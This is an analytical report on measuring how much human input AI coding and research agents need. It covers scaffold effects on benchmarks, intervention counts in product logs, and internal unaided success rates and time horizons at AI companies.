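Liu and Han provide the best measurement for late 2026. They ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, because an agent's results vary from run to run. On 445 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the scaffold reversed the result on 13% of problems at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model reversed 26%.

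Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, scored 95.1% with Claude Code and 93.1% with mini-SWE-agent. This two-point gap is smaller than Sonnet 4's five-point gap, but gaps have to shrink as scores approach 100%. As a share of the problems each model failed with the minimal scaffold, the gap was larger for Opus 5.5 (29%) than for Sonnet 4 (14%). On the 45 hardest problems, which leave more room for a difference, Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code and 37 with mini-SWE-agent.

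Harder benchmarks give similar results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold accounts for 0.3% of the variation in success across three models, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on the same code, which is closer to how developers work. All four models tested passed at least as often with mini-SWE-agent as with any of three fuller scaffolds.

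METR reached the same conclusion for time horizons in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR usually uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the best one runs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is also a plain loop but has a better editing tool. Claude Code can start extra agents to search or plan. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds.

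METR resampled its results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its time horizon barely changed.

METR warns that its connections to the two products were rough. It also points out that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. Commercial scaffolds may therefore save human time by making agents easier to supervise, a benefit that tests without a user can't measure.

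For coding, the scaffold gap is now of little use to a forecaster because it was already near zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and time horizons have kept growing since. Scaffolds still affect cost, though. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

### Where scaffolds still matter

Outside ordinary coding, the gap can be wide even for strong models. Starace tested five models on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst of three scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. But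 the simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, and Starace had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have replaced some of the scaffolds' planning.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, shows an even larger difference. The leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42% for that model with CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for the benchmark, while the page for *Claude Code* lists 78%. The organisers also fixed some grading errors, and they retired the challenge in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. A general product beat the specialised scaffold, so better performance required less work per task. Testing the model only with CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated what it could do alone.

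Memory management matters when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to a context of about 20,000 tokens and compared two versions of one scaffold. The version that shortened old results and responded to stalled work solved 72 of 169 problems, while the other solved 43.

### How training distorts the gap

A model's developer can also train it on examples from one particular scaffold. The model then learns that scaffold's conventions along with the skill, and the gap partly measures familiarity. Thangarajah and colleagues compared an open model before and after another group trained it on runs from OpenHands, a full-featured open-source scaffold. (The OpenHands scores are the ones its developers reported.)

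| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Scaffold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.2% | 14.0% | 11.2 points |
| After training on OpenHands | 49.7% | 20.4% | 29.3 points |

The model improved with both scaffolds, yet its gap more than doubled. Someone who tracked only the gap would conclude that the model had become more dependent on human engineering.

Training on a minimal scaffold has the opposite effect. *Orchard* (2026) trained models on either OpenHands or mini-SWE-agent and tested each model on both. The models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of problems with the scaffold they had trained on and only 19% to 28% with the other. A model trained on mini-SWE-agent would have a large negative gap, making full-featured scaffolds look harmful. Because many public tests use mini-SWE-agent, developers have a reason to train on it, and a gap near zero could partly reflect that training.

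A fairer test uses several scaffolds, including some that the model hasn't trained on. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, tests the model in six scaffolds and finds that its abilities carry over well. Liu and Han also ran an earlier DeepSeek model in the company's own scaffold, and its score was within the range of the other three. The severe losses in *DCAS* and *Orchard* come from smaller models trained on narrow sets of examples, so those losses may not apply to the leading models.

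Models can also take over scaffold work. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 revised a scaffold after studying records of earlier runs. The revised scaffold raised the success rate of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 30.0% to 35.6% on a test of general-assistant tasks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), models built scaffolds for a smaller model. All 11 set-ups helped on average, but a scaffold based on human engineering still did better where fixed rules couldn't capture the reasoning. In such cases of models doing scaffold work, human input falls even if the scaffold remains as elaborate as before.

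### What companies still build by hand

Benchmarks suggest that a capable model needs little more than a command line, but companies were using much more structure when Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers for *Measuring Agents in Production*. The paper combines a survey covering 86 agents in pilot or full use with 20 detailed case studies. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agents ran before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. For comparison, one DeepSeek model in Liu and Han's tests took more than 100 steps on hard coding problems.

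The low limits were mostly deliberate. Developers gave up some capability to keep agents predictable, so the ten-step figure describes the autonomy they granted. In the survey, 74% also relied mainly on human evaluation, although only 31 people answered that question and they could choose several methods.

Teams also put a lot of work into the prompts and software around the model. Among 53 respondents, 79% wrote their prompts by hand, some with a model's help. In 17 of the 20 case studies, teams had built their own agent software, and in 16 they had fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that prepared insurance approvals always checked coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. Some teams kept using old models because a new one would break the prompts and software built for the old one, so a better model can temporarily add to human work. The data date from April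 to November 2025 and come largely from the researchers' professional networks, so they are a baseline for later surveys, not a description of late 2026.

Newer usage data suggest that people increasingly reuse their instructions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of "skills" in OpenAI's Codex. A skill is a shareable folder of written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with programs and reference files. The share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Inside OpenAI it was 96.2%. These figures include skills that come with the product, such as image generation, so the share of people using instructions that they or their colleagues had written was lower. But plugins and custom skills accounted for most of the growth.

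Suppose someone at the online shop spends 120 minutes writing a skill for adding export features. The skill cuts the time spent on instructions for each such task from 10 minutes to two. If the other 61 minutes in the earlier 71-minute example stay the same, human input per task depends on how often the team uses the skill.

| Times used | Writing and instructions per task | Total human minutes per task | Ratio to 240-minute task |
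|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 87 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 10 | 71 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 64.2 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 63.1 | 0.26 |

The skill breaks even at 15 uses. Between five uses and 1,000, the ratio falls by more than a quarter even though the model stays the same. A better measure of whether models need less scaffolding is how long people take to set up an agent for a kind of task it hasn't done before, because reuse can't shorten that time.

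## How often people step in while an agent works

People may still have to intervene while an agent works, even after it has a scaffold and a brief. Coding products log every message and click, so the companies that run them can count interventions over millions of sessions. Anthropic's count of interventions by its own staff fell by more than a third in the last months of 2025. Whether such a fall means models need less help depends on what the company counts, who uses the agent and which tasks they give it.

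### What the logs count

A session is one continuous conversation with an agent, and a turn is the agent's work between two human messages. During a turn, the agent may ask for approval to run a command or ask a question about the task, and the person may interrupt. The person's next message may correct the result, add a request or move on to something else.

Suppose the developer at the online shop sends the brief for the spreadsheet download. The agent asks whether to include refunded orders, and the developer answers. The agent then asks permission to run eight commands, and the developer approves each one. The developer interrupts once because the agent is editing the wrong file. When the agent finishes, the developer reports that the totals are wrong. After the agent fixes them, the developer asks for one more column and tells the agent to save the work.

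| What counts as stepping in | Events included | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Every human action after the brief | 8 approvals, 1 answer, 1 interruption, 1 error report, 2 further requests | 13 |
| Anything that corrects, redirects or unblocks | 8 approvals, 1 answer, 1 interruption, 1 error report | 11 |
| The same, with automatic approval switched on | 1 answer, 1 interruption, 1 error report | 3 |
| Corrections only | 1 interruption, 1 error report | 2 |
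| Interruptions only | 1 interruption | 1 |

Automatic approval cuts the number of interventions from 11 to 3, although the model does exactly the same work. The reduction in time is proportionally much smaller, because eight clicks may take under a minute in total and one redirection may take several minutes. The number of interventions per session also depends on how the developer divides the work. If the developer opens a new session to fix the totals, the three remaining interventions are spread across two sessions, an average of 1.5 each.

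The differences are just as large in real logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%, meaning that their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did at least one of these in 50.2% of turns, about eleven times the rate for interruptions alone.

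The larger figure is also less certain. A language model labelled the pushback, and it correctly judged whether a message was pushback 79% of the time in a test on 100 hand-labelled messages. Under its instructions, it also counted a user's change of mind as a correction. The agent has done nothing wrong in that case, and the message counts as a late instruction in the first section's sum. Such changes are probably common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went.

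Even figures from the same company may not be comparable. In a study of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts, Anthropic found that human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August. In a later study of agent autonomy, it found that interventions per session among its staff fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 by December. Joining the two series would show human input jumping by about a third in August, so Anthropic must have counted different events or sessions. But each series fell by at least a third, so the downward trend is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

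### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

The February 2026 study introduced in the first section reported the fall from 5.4 to 3.3. It covers millions of interactions, some from Claude Code and the rest from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but on the API it sees only single tool calls and can't reliably link them into sessions.

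Over the same months, August to December 2025, the success rate on the internal users' hardest tasks doubled. This is some evidence that people weren't intervening less just because they had stopped paying attention, which would be more likely to make results worse than better. But Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty and judged which tasks had succeeded from the transcripts, which would not show an error that someone found a week later. Anthropic's staff also know the models unusually well and had several more months to get better at using them.

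The study's best-known figure is the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, so the growth was confined to roughly the longest 1% of turns.

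Turn length is a poor measure of human input. A faster model shortens turns, as does splitting the work among subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), while waiting lengthens them. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code logs from client companies in 2026, describes one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated test process to finish. Jellyfish Research puts the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes, including idle time, while Baumann and colleagues put it at 55 minutes. The median is one minute for Jellyfish Research and about 20 seconds for Baumann and colleagues, but Jellyfish Research's formula can't give a turn less than one minute.

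Anthropic also found that experienced users of Claude Code skip manual approval more often than new users, but interrupt more often too. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. A user who has turned on automatic approval has to watch the agent and interrupt it when something goes wrong. With experience, human input would therefore appear to fall if measured by approvals but rise if measured by interruptions. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering.

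Another weakness is that the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. And Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval is just people changing a setting they never wanted.

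On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way. These percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right about the calls it had classified as having no human involvement.

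Anthropic also used Claude to group the reasons for stopping. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 14% of interruptions, people had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves, which doesn't point to any failure. Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%). In 12% of its stops, it lacked a password or some other form of access that a more capable model would also lack.

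Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found instead that Claude Code asked a question in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two groups of users differ, and the researchers may also have identified questions differently. A good question early on can prevent a long repair later, so a rise in questions isn't necessarily bad.

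### One person with several agents

Interventions per session are easy to interpret when a person runs one agent at a time, but that is becoming less typical. The Codex study by Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point in the week. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once, while 28.6% of OpenAI staff ran five or more.

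These are peak figures. Two agents counted as simultaneous if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds, so a user could qualify with one brief overlap in a week. The median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock.

Running agents in parallel can lower the number of interventions per session in two ways. Suppose a developer usually intervenes four times in an hour-long session with one agent. If the developer splits the same job among four agents and still intervenes four times in all, the average falls to one per session, though the job needed just as much help. If the developer instead runs four separate jobs at once and intervenes twice in each, the number per session halves, but the developer now intervenes eight times an hour and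 has less attention for each agent. Some problems that would once have led to an intervention may then go unnoticed.

Counting the person's time avoids the first problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. It divided each person's day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. If a developer writes to three agents between 10:00 and 10:10, this method counts ten minutes, whereas adding up the three sessions separately would give 30.

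METR then used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people spent. The inverse is the ratio of human input to task size from the first section, which ranged from about 0.67 down to 0.08. The person with the largest time saving ran an average of 2.32 main agents, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

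The true ratios are probably higher. The logs don't capture time people spend reading an agent's work without typing, and the language model usually gave longer estimates than people did when METR checked it on 34 examples. People also give agents tasks they expect the agents to do well. Still, of the log-based measures here, METR's comes closest to measuring human minutes per unit of work, and a company could repeat it every month.

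### Whether models could do more than users allow

The longest turns are part of Anthropic's evidence for the "deployment overhang" described in the first section. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also helped lengthen them.

A sudden improvement in the model could still look gradual in a seven-day average over all users, because people don't all switch to a new model on its first day and need time to find out what it can do. When Jellyfish Research separated the longest turns by model, those of Claude Opus 4.6 held at around 70 to 100 minutes. Those of Opus 4.7 began lower, passed 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Jellyfish Research concludes that the newer model extended how long agents can run, but 90 minutes is within the older model's range. The pattern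 looks more like a burst of experimentation after a launch.

Comparisons that hold the model fixed give better evidence that product design and users affect how often people step in. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent has gone wrong and steers it back. In a live experiment, sessions with the system had 4.2% fewer interventions by engineers than sessions without it. The effect is small, but it comes from the software around the model. Many such product improvements over a year could steadily reduce human input, and a log of that input would not show the cause.

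Users' knowledge of the task is more strongly associated with how much an agent does per prompt. In the roughly 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions by Claude, while each prompt from an expert led to about 12. The gap was smaller but remained when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and model family. "Expert" here means someone who understands the problem, such as an accountant who knows which rules a reconciliation program must enforce. If users learn, or if a company gives its agents to people who know the work better, prompts per action will fall even if the model stays the same.

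Johnston and colleagues make a similar argument about organisations. Use of agents clearly differs between places with access to the same model, so capability alone doesn't determine how people use them. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, receive training and work close to the people who build the product. They delegate much more, which shows that heavier delegation is possible in at least one workplace. The data don't show whether the delegated work was good, or whether an ordinary company's tasks would suit the same level of delegation.

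People may give an agent more latitude without trusting it more. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Anthropic added a mode to Claude Code that automates more approvals, partly to reduce the fatigue of answering these prompts. A user may turn it on because they find the agent reliable or because they are tired of approving its actions.

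There is good evidence that people using the same models grant them very different amounts of autonomy. The overhang is a stronger claim, because it requires that the work people now supervise would have turned out well without them. Inside Anthropic, success rose as interventions fell, which is consistent with an overhang but equally consistent with better models. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after nearly half of turns, which suggests that many still had something to correct. An overhang seems likely for experienced users on familiar tasks. Measuring it would require randomly assigning the same tasks to closer or looser supervision and comparing the finished work.

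### When the tasks change

From January to September 2026, the rates of interruption, pushback and agent questions in Baumann and colleagues' data stayed roughly constant. The time horizon of the best models would have more than quadrupled over those eight months at the doubling time of 3.6 months reported for METR's latest measurements. Interventions may not track capability, or people may have given better agents harder work, which kept the need for help per turn about the same.

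The choice of tasks can greatly affect how often people step in. Suppose easy tasks need one intervention on average and hard ones need six.

| Situation | Easy task | Hard task | Share of hard tasks | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 6 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Same model, easier mix | 1 | 6 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Better model, harder mix | 0.5 | 4 | 80% | 3.3 |
| Better model, original mix | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 2.25 |

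In the second row the average falls by 43%, and the model hasn't improved at all. In the third, the model needs half as much help on easy tasks and a third less on hard ones, yet the average barely moves. The last row applies the original mix to the better model and recovers the real improvement, a fall of 36%. (Counts of human takeovers in self-driving cars raise the same difficulty, since some roads are much easier than others.)

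The tasks people actually give agents have changed about as sharply. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request in December 2025 that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. The paper's headline figure, a nearly tenfold rise, counts from the start of the year. A language model estimated the times from the text of requests sent by a random 0.1% of individual accounts that had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The figures describe requests, which Codex may not have completed.

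Heavier use may explain part of the rise, because someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a long one, but it can't explain all of it. If users were all alike and had only sent more requests of the same kinds, an increase this large would have meant that nearly every user also sent a one-hour task. The share who did rose only from 35.4% to 70.2%, so people also seem to have moved towards longer tasks.

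Anthropic also found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Between February and August 2025, the average complexity of its own staff's tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%.

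An easier mix of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions. At the rates in the example, hard tasks would have had to drop from 88% of sessions to 46%, but most of the evidence suggests that the work got harder. The true improvement may be larger than the raw count suggests, although the people and the product were also changing.

Logs of interactive use can also understate the fall in human input. Once an agent can do a job without help, a team may schedule it to run automatically, and the job then disappears from those logs. Anthropic's expertise study excludes non-interactive sessions, which make up a substantial share of activity, so it covers only sessions that still involve a person. Human input per interactive session could stay flat for years while more and more work ran automatically.

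### Measuring on a fixed basket of tasks

One way to compare models is to give them all the same tasks and count the help each one gets, much as statistical agencies track consumer prices by pricing the same basket of goods each month. Companies can approximate this from logs by comparing only sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, as Anthropic did when it studied expertise. But two sessions with the same label may still differ a lot, and users still decide when to step in.

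In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a set of 109 coding tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, many of them from SWE-chat. They kept the sessions in which they could restore the original code, identify what the user wanted and check the outcome. A language model plays the user, using a description of the original user's goals and the circumstances in which that person spoke up. After each turn by the new agent, the simulated user sends a message or stays silent, depending on what the agent has done.

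An explicit correction counts as 1 and a softer hint as 0.2. New requirements, ordinary questions and approvals count as 0, which avoids much of the ambiguity in logs. Wu and colleagues ran seven models in the OpenCode scaffold, twice on every task.

| Model | Runs that solved the task | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
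| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Models with higher solve rates needed fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92). Most of this correlation comes from the models at the top and bottom of the table. The four in the middle needed nearly the same number of corrections, 1.53 to 1.59, though their solve rates ranged from 52% to 58%. Corrections also didn't always fall between successive models from the same developer. They fell by 13% from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 but hardly changed from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, while solve rates improved in both cases.

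Four people compared simulated sessions with real ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the simulated user can't interrupt mid-turn or edit files. Fewer than 1% of the recorded sessions passed the filters, so the basket leaves out vague and open-ended work. The count also includes runs that failed despite the corrections. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation would instead measure how much help each model needs to reach the same success rate.

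The correlation shows only that models which succeed more often also need fewer corrections, not that corrections fall first, as a leading indicator would require. Researchers can't collect new logs for a model that people have stopped using, but they can run a fixed basket of tasks on any old model that is still available. They could therefore test several years of releases on the same tasks and see whether corrections started to fall before models could finish tasks of that size alone.

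## How much delegated work AI companies' agents finish unaided

The unaided success rate is the share of tasks people delegate to an agent that it completes without intervention, grouped by how long they would take a person. It is a more direct measure than a count of interventions, which doesn't show how many tasks the agent could have finished without them. It resembles METR's time horizon, except that the tasks come from people's daily work instead of a test suite.

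OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, in two 2026 reports on its own research staff, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November). "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### How OpenAI scores a task

OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. It measures success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of past work. Each task gets an estimate of how long a person would need, a judgment of whether it succeeded, and a label for whether anyone intervened. OpenAI includes only tasks whose true outcome it can determine, and it leaves out any point on its chart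 based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing, a task that would take an experienced person five hours. If the agent finds and fixes the fault without another message from the researcher, the task counts as an unaided success in the four-to-eight-hour band. If the researcher first has to point the agent to the right log file, it counts as a success with an intervention.

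Like a count of interventions, the rate can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Researchers may delegate different tasks, or they may turn on automatic approval, which affects the rate if the classifier counts approval clicks. The rate also falls when a researcher redirects an agent that would have corrected itself. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier for agents than open-ended research.

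Still, the measure has a big advantage over a count of interventions. If people step in less because they have stopped paying attention, interventions fall, but unaided success rises only if the work turns out well. The measure's main weakness is that it ignores how much time people spend. A success counts as aided whether someone gave a ten-second hint or an afternoon of help, and time spent on instructions and review isn't counted at all.

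### From 23% to 46% in seven months

Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose in several ranges of task length, but OpenAI found that agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the last six months of data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long.

Those hours are how long the tasks would take a person. Fortune (2026) wrongly described the tasks as ones that "took agents between four and eight hours", while eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported the measure correctly. The distinction matters because needing help once in a forty-minute run is very different from needing it once in a working day.

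The November report gives unaided success rates for two bands, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises.

| Human-equivalent time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were finishing a larger share of the longer tasks than they had finished of the shorter tasks in March. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the figures don't continue the series in the September report.

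Some of the remaining tasks succeeded with human help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported a 25% unaided success rate on one type of work and counted the other 75% as failures, though some of those tasks may also have succeeded with help. If people still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that agents succeeded on more than 70% of these tasks, with or without help. The two figures come from different methods and months, so this is only a rough guide.

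The type of work matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October, its agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs and 25% when writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A change in which tasks researchers delegate could therefore produce much of the improvement. If they delegated only these two types of work and the success rates stayed the same, raising monitoring from 20% to 50% of tasks would raise average success from 36% to 52%.

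This worry has some basis, because monitoring was one of the categories in which OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents most between January and August. OpenAI cautions that changes in delegation may have contributed to the higher rates. Success rates for each type of work within each band would separate the two causes.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with agents finishing only a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, because a system that needs direction can still be useful. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

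### Agent-workdays

OpenAI also compares how long agents run with how long people work. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, added up across agents, so four agents running for two hours each make one. Before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

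These figures give an upper bound on how much human attention each agent can get. If researchers spent their whole eight-hour day supervising agents, each hour of agent time would receive about 19 minutes of human attention at the August ratio and 10.5 minutes at the October one. The real averages must be lower, since researchers also do other things.

But running time, like turn length, includes waiting, failed attempts, and work that nobody would have paid a person to do. eWeek points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science. The agents' cost is no better a measure of output. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September, but OpenAI says part of such increases can come from switching to more expensive models.

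Very little of what agents wrote for researchers was high-level planning. Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

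Agents have also replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from one another. Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal technical support channels fell during 2026, and the company doesn't think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. Fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. Logs of conversations between people and agents would not show this fall in human input, because they don't include the colleagues who used to answer the questions.

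### A horizon of about 12 minutes

METR's time horizons and OpenAI's internal figures use the same unit, so they can be compared. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. For matched models at 80% success, it finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

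His benchmark figures rest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks at once. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, since early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

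The parameter *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method can rank two models that have no benchmarks in common, provided that results from other models connect their benchmarks.

The index has arbitrary units and doesn't directly measure hours. To convert a score to hours, an analyst works out how METR horizons have grown with index scores among models that have both, then uses that relationship to estimate a newer model's horizon from its score. Naam's conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google.

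Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Agents at these companies would therefore finish four out of five delegated tasks unaided only if the tasks took a person about ten minutes.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates gives a similar answer. This assumes that the typical task in each band lies at the geometric mean of the band's limits (about 2.8 hours for one band and 5.7 hours for the other) and that success follows the same S-shaped curve that METR uses.

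| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The table also helps explain why people disagree about the speed of progress when looking at the same data. Naam emphasises that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's data predict, and it barely changes in the table. But the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is somewhat longer than the 3.6 months reported for METR's latest measurements.

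The 50% figures are more trustworthy than the 80% figures because the observed success rates, 35% and 46%, are close to 50%. The 80% figures extrapolate to tasks about ten times shorter than those used in the calculation. Gains on hard tasks can also keep the 80% figures low, as with METR's curves. Measuring unaided success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would show directly whether agents are as unreliable on short tasks as the curve implies.

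Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on one of its models, also describes limited autonomy. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

### Reasons for the gap

In an addendum, Naam addresses three criticisms of his comparison, including that ECI may not be the right measure. The conversion is certainly questionable at 26.7 hours. METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, even at 50% success, and an 80% horizon is harder to measure than a 50% one. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore have an uncertain numerator, as do the ratios for matched models, to a lesser extent.

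But if an index built from benchmarks is a poor guide to real work, that supports Naam's larger point. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, which leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work, even in computer science. He credits METR with recognising this problem and working on it.

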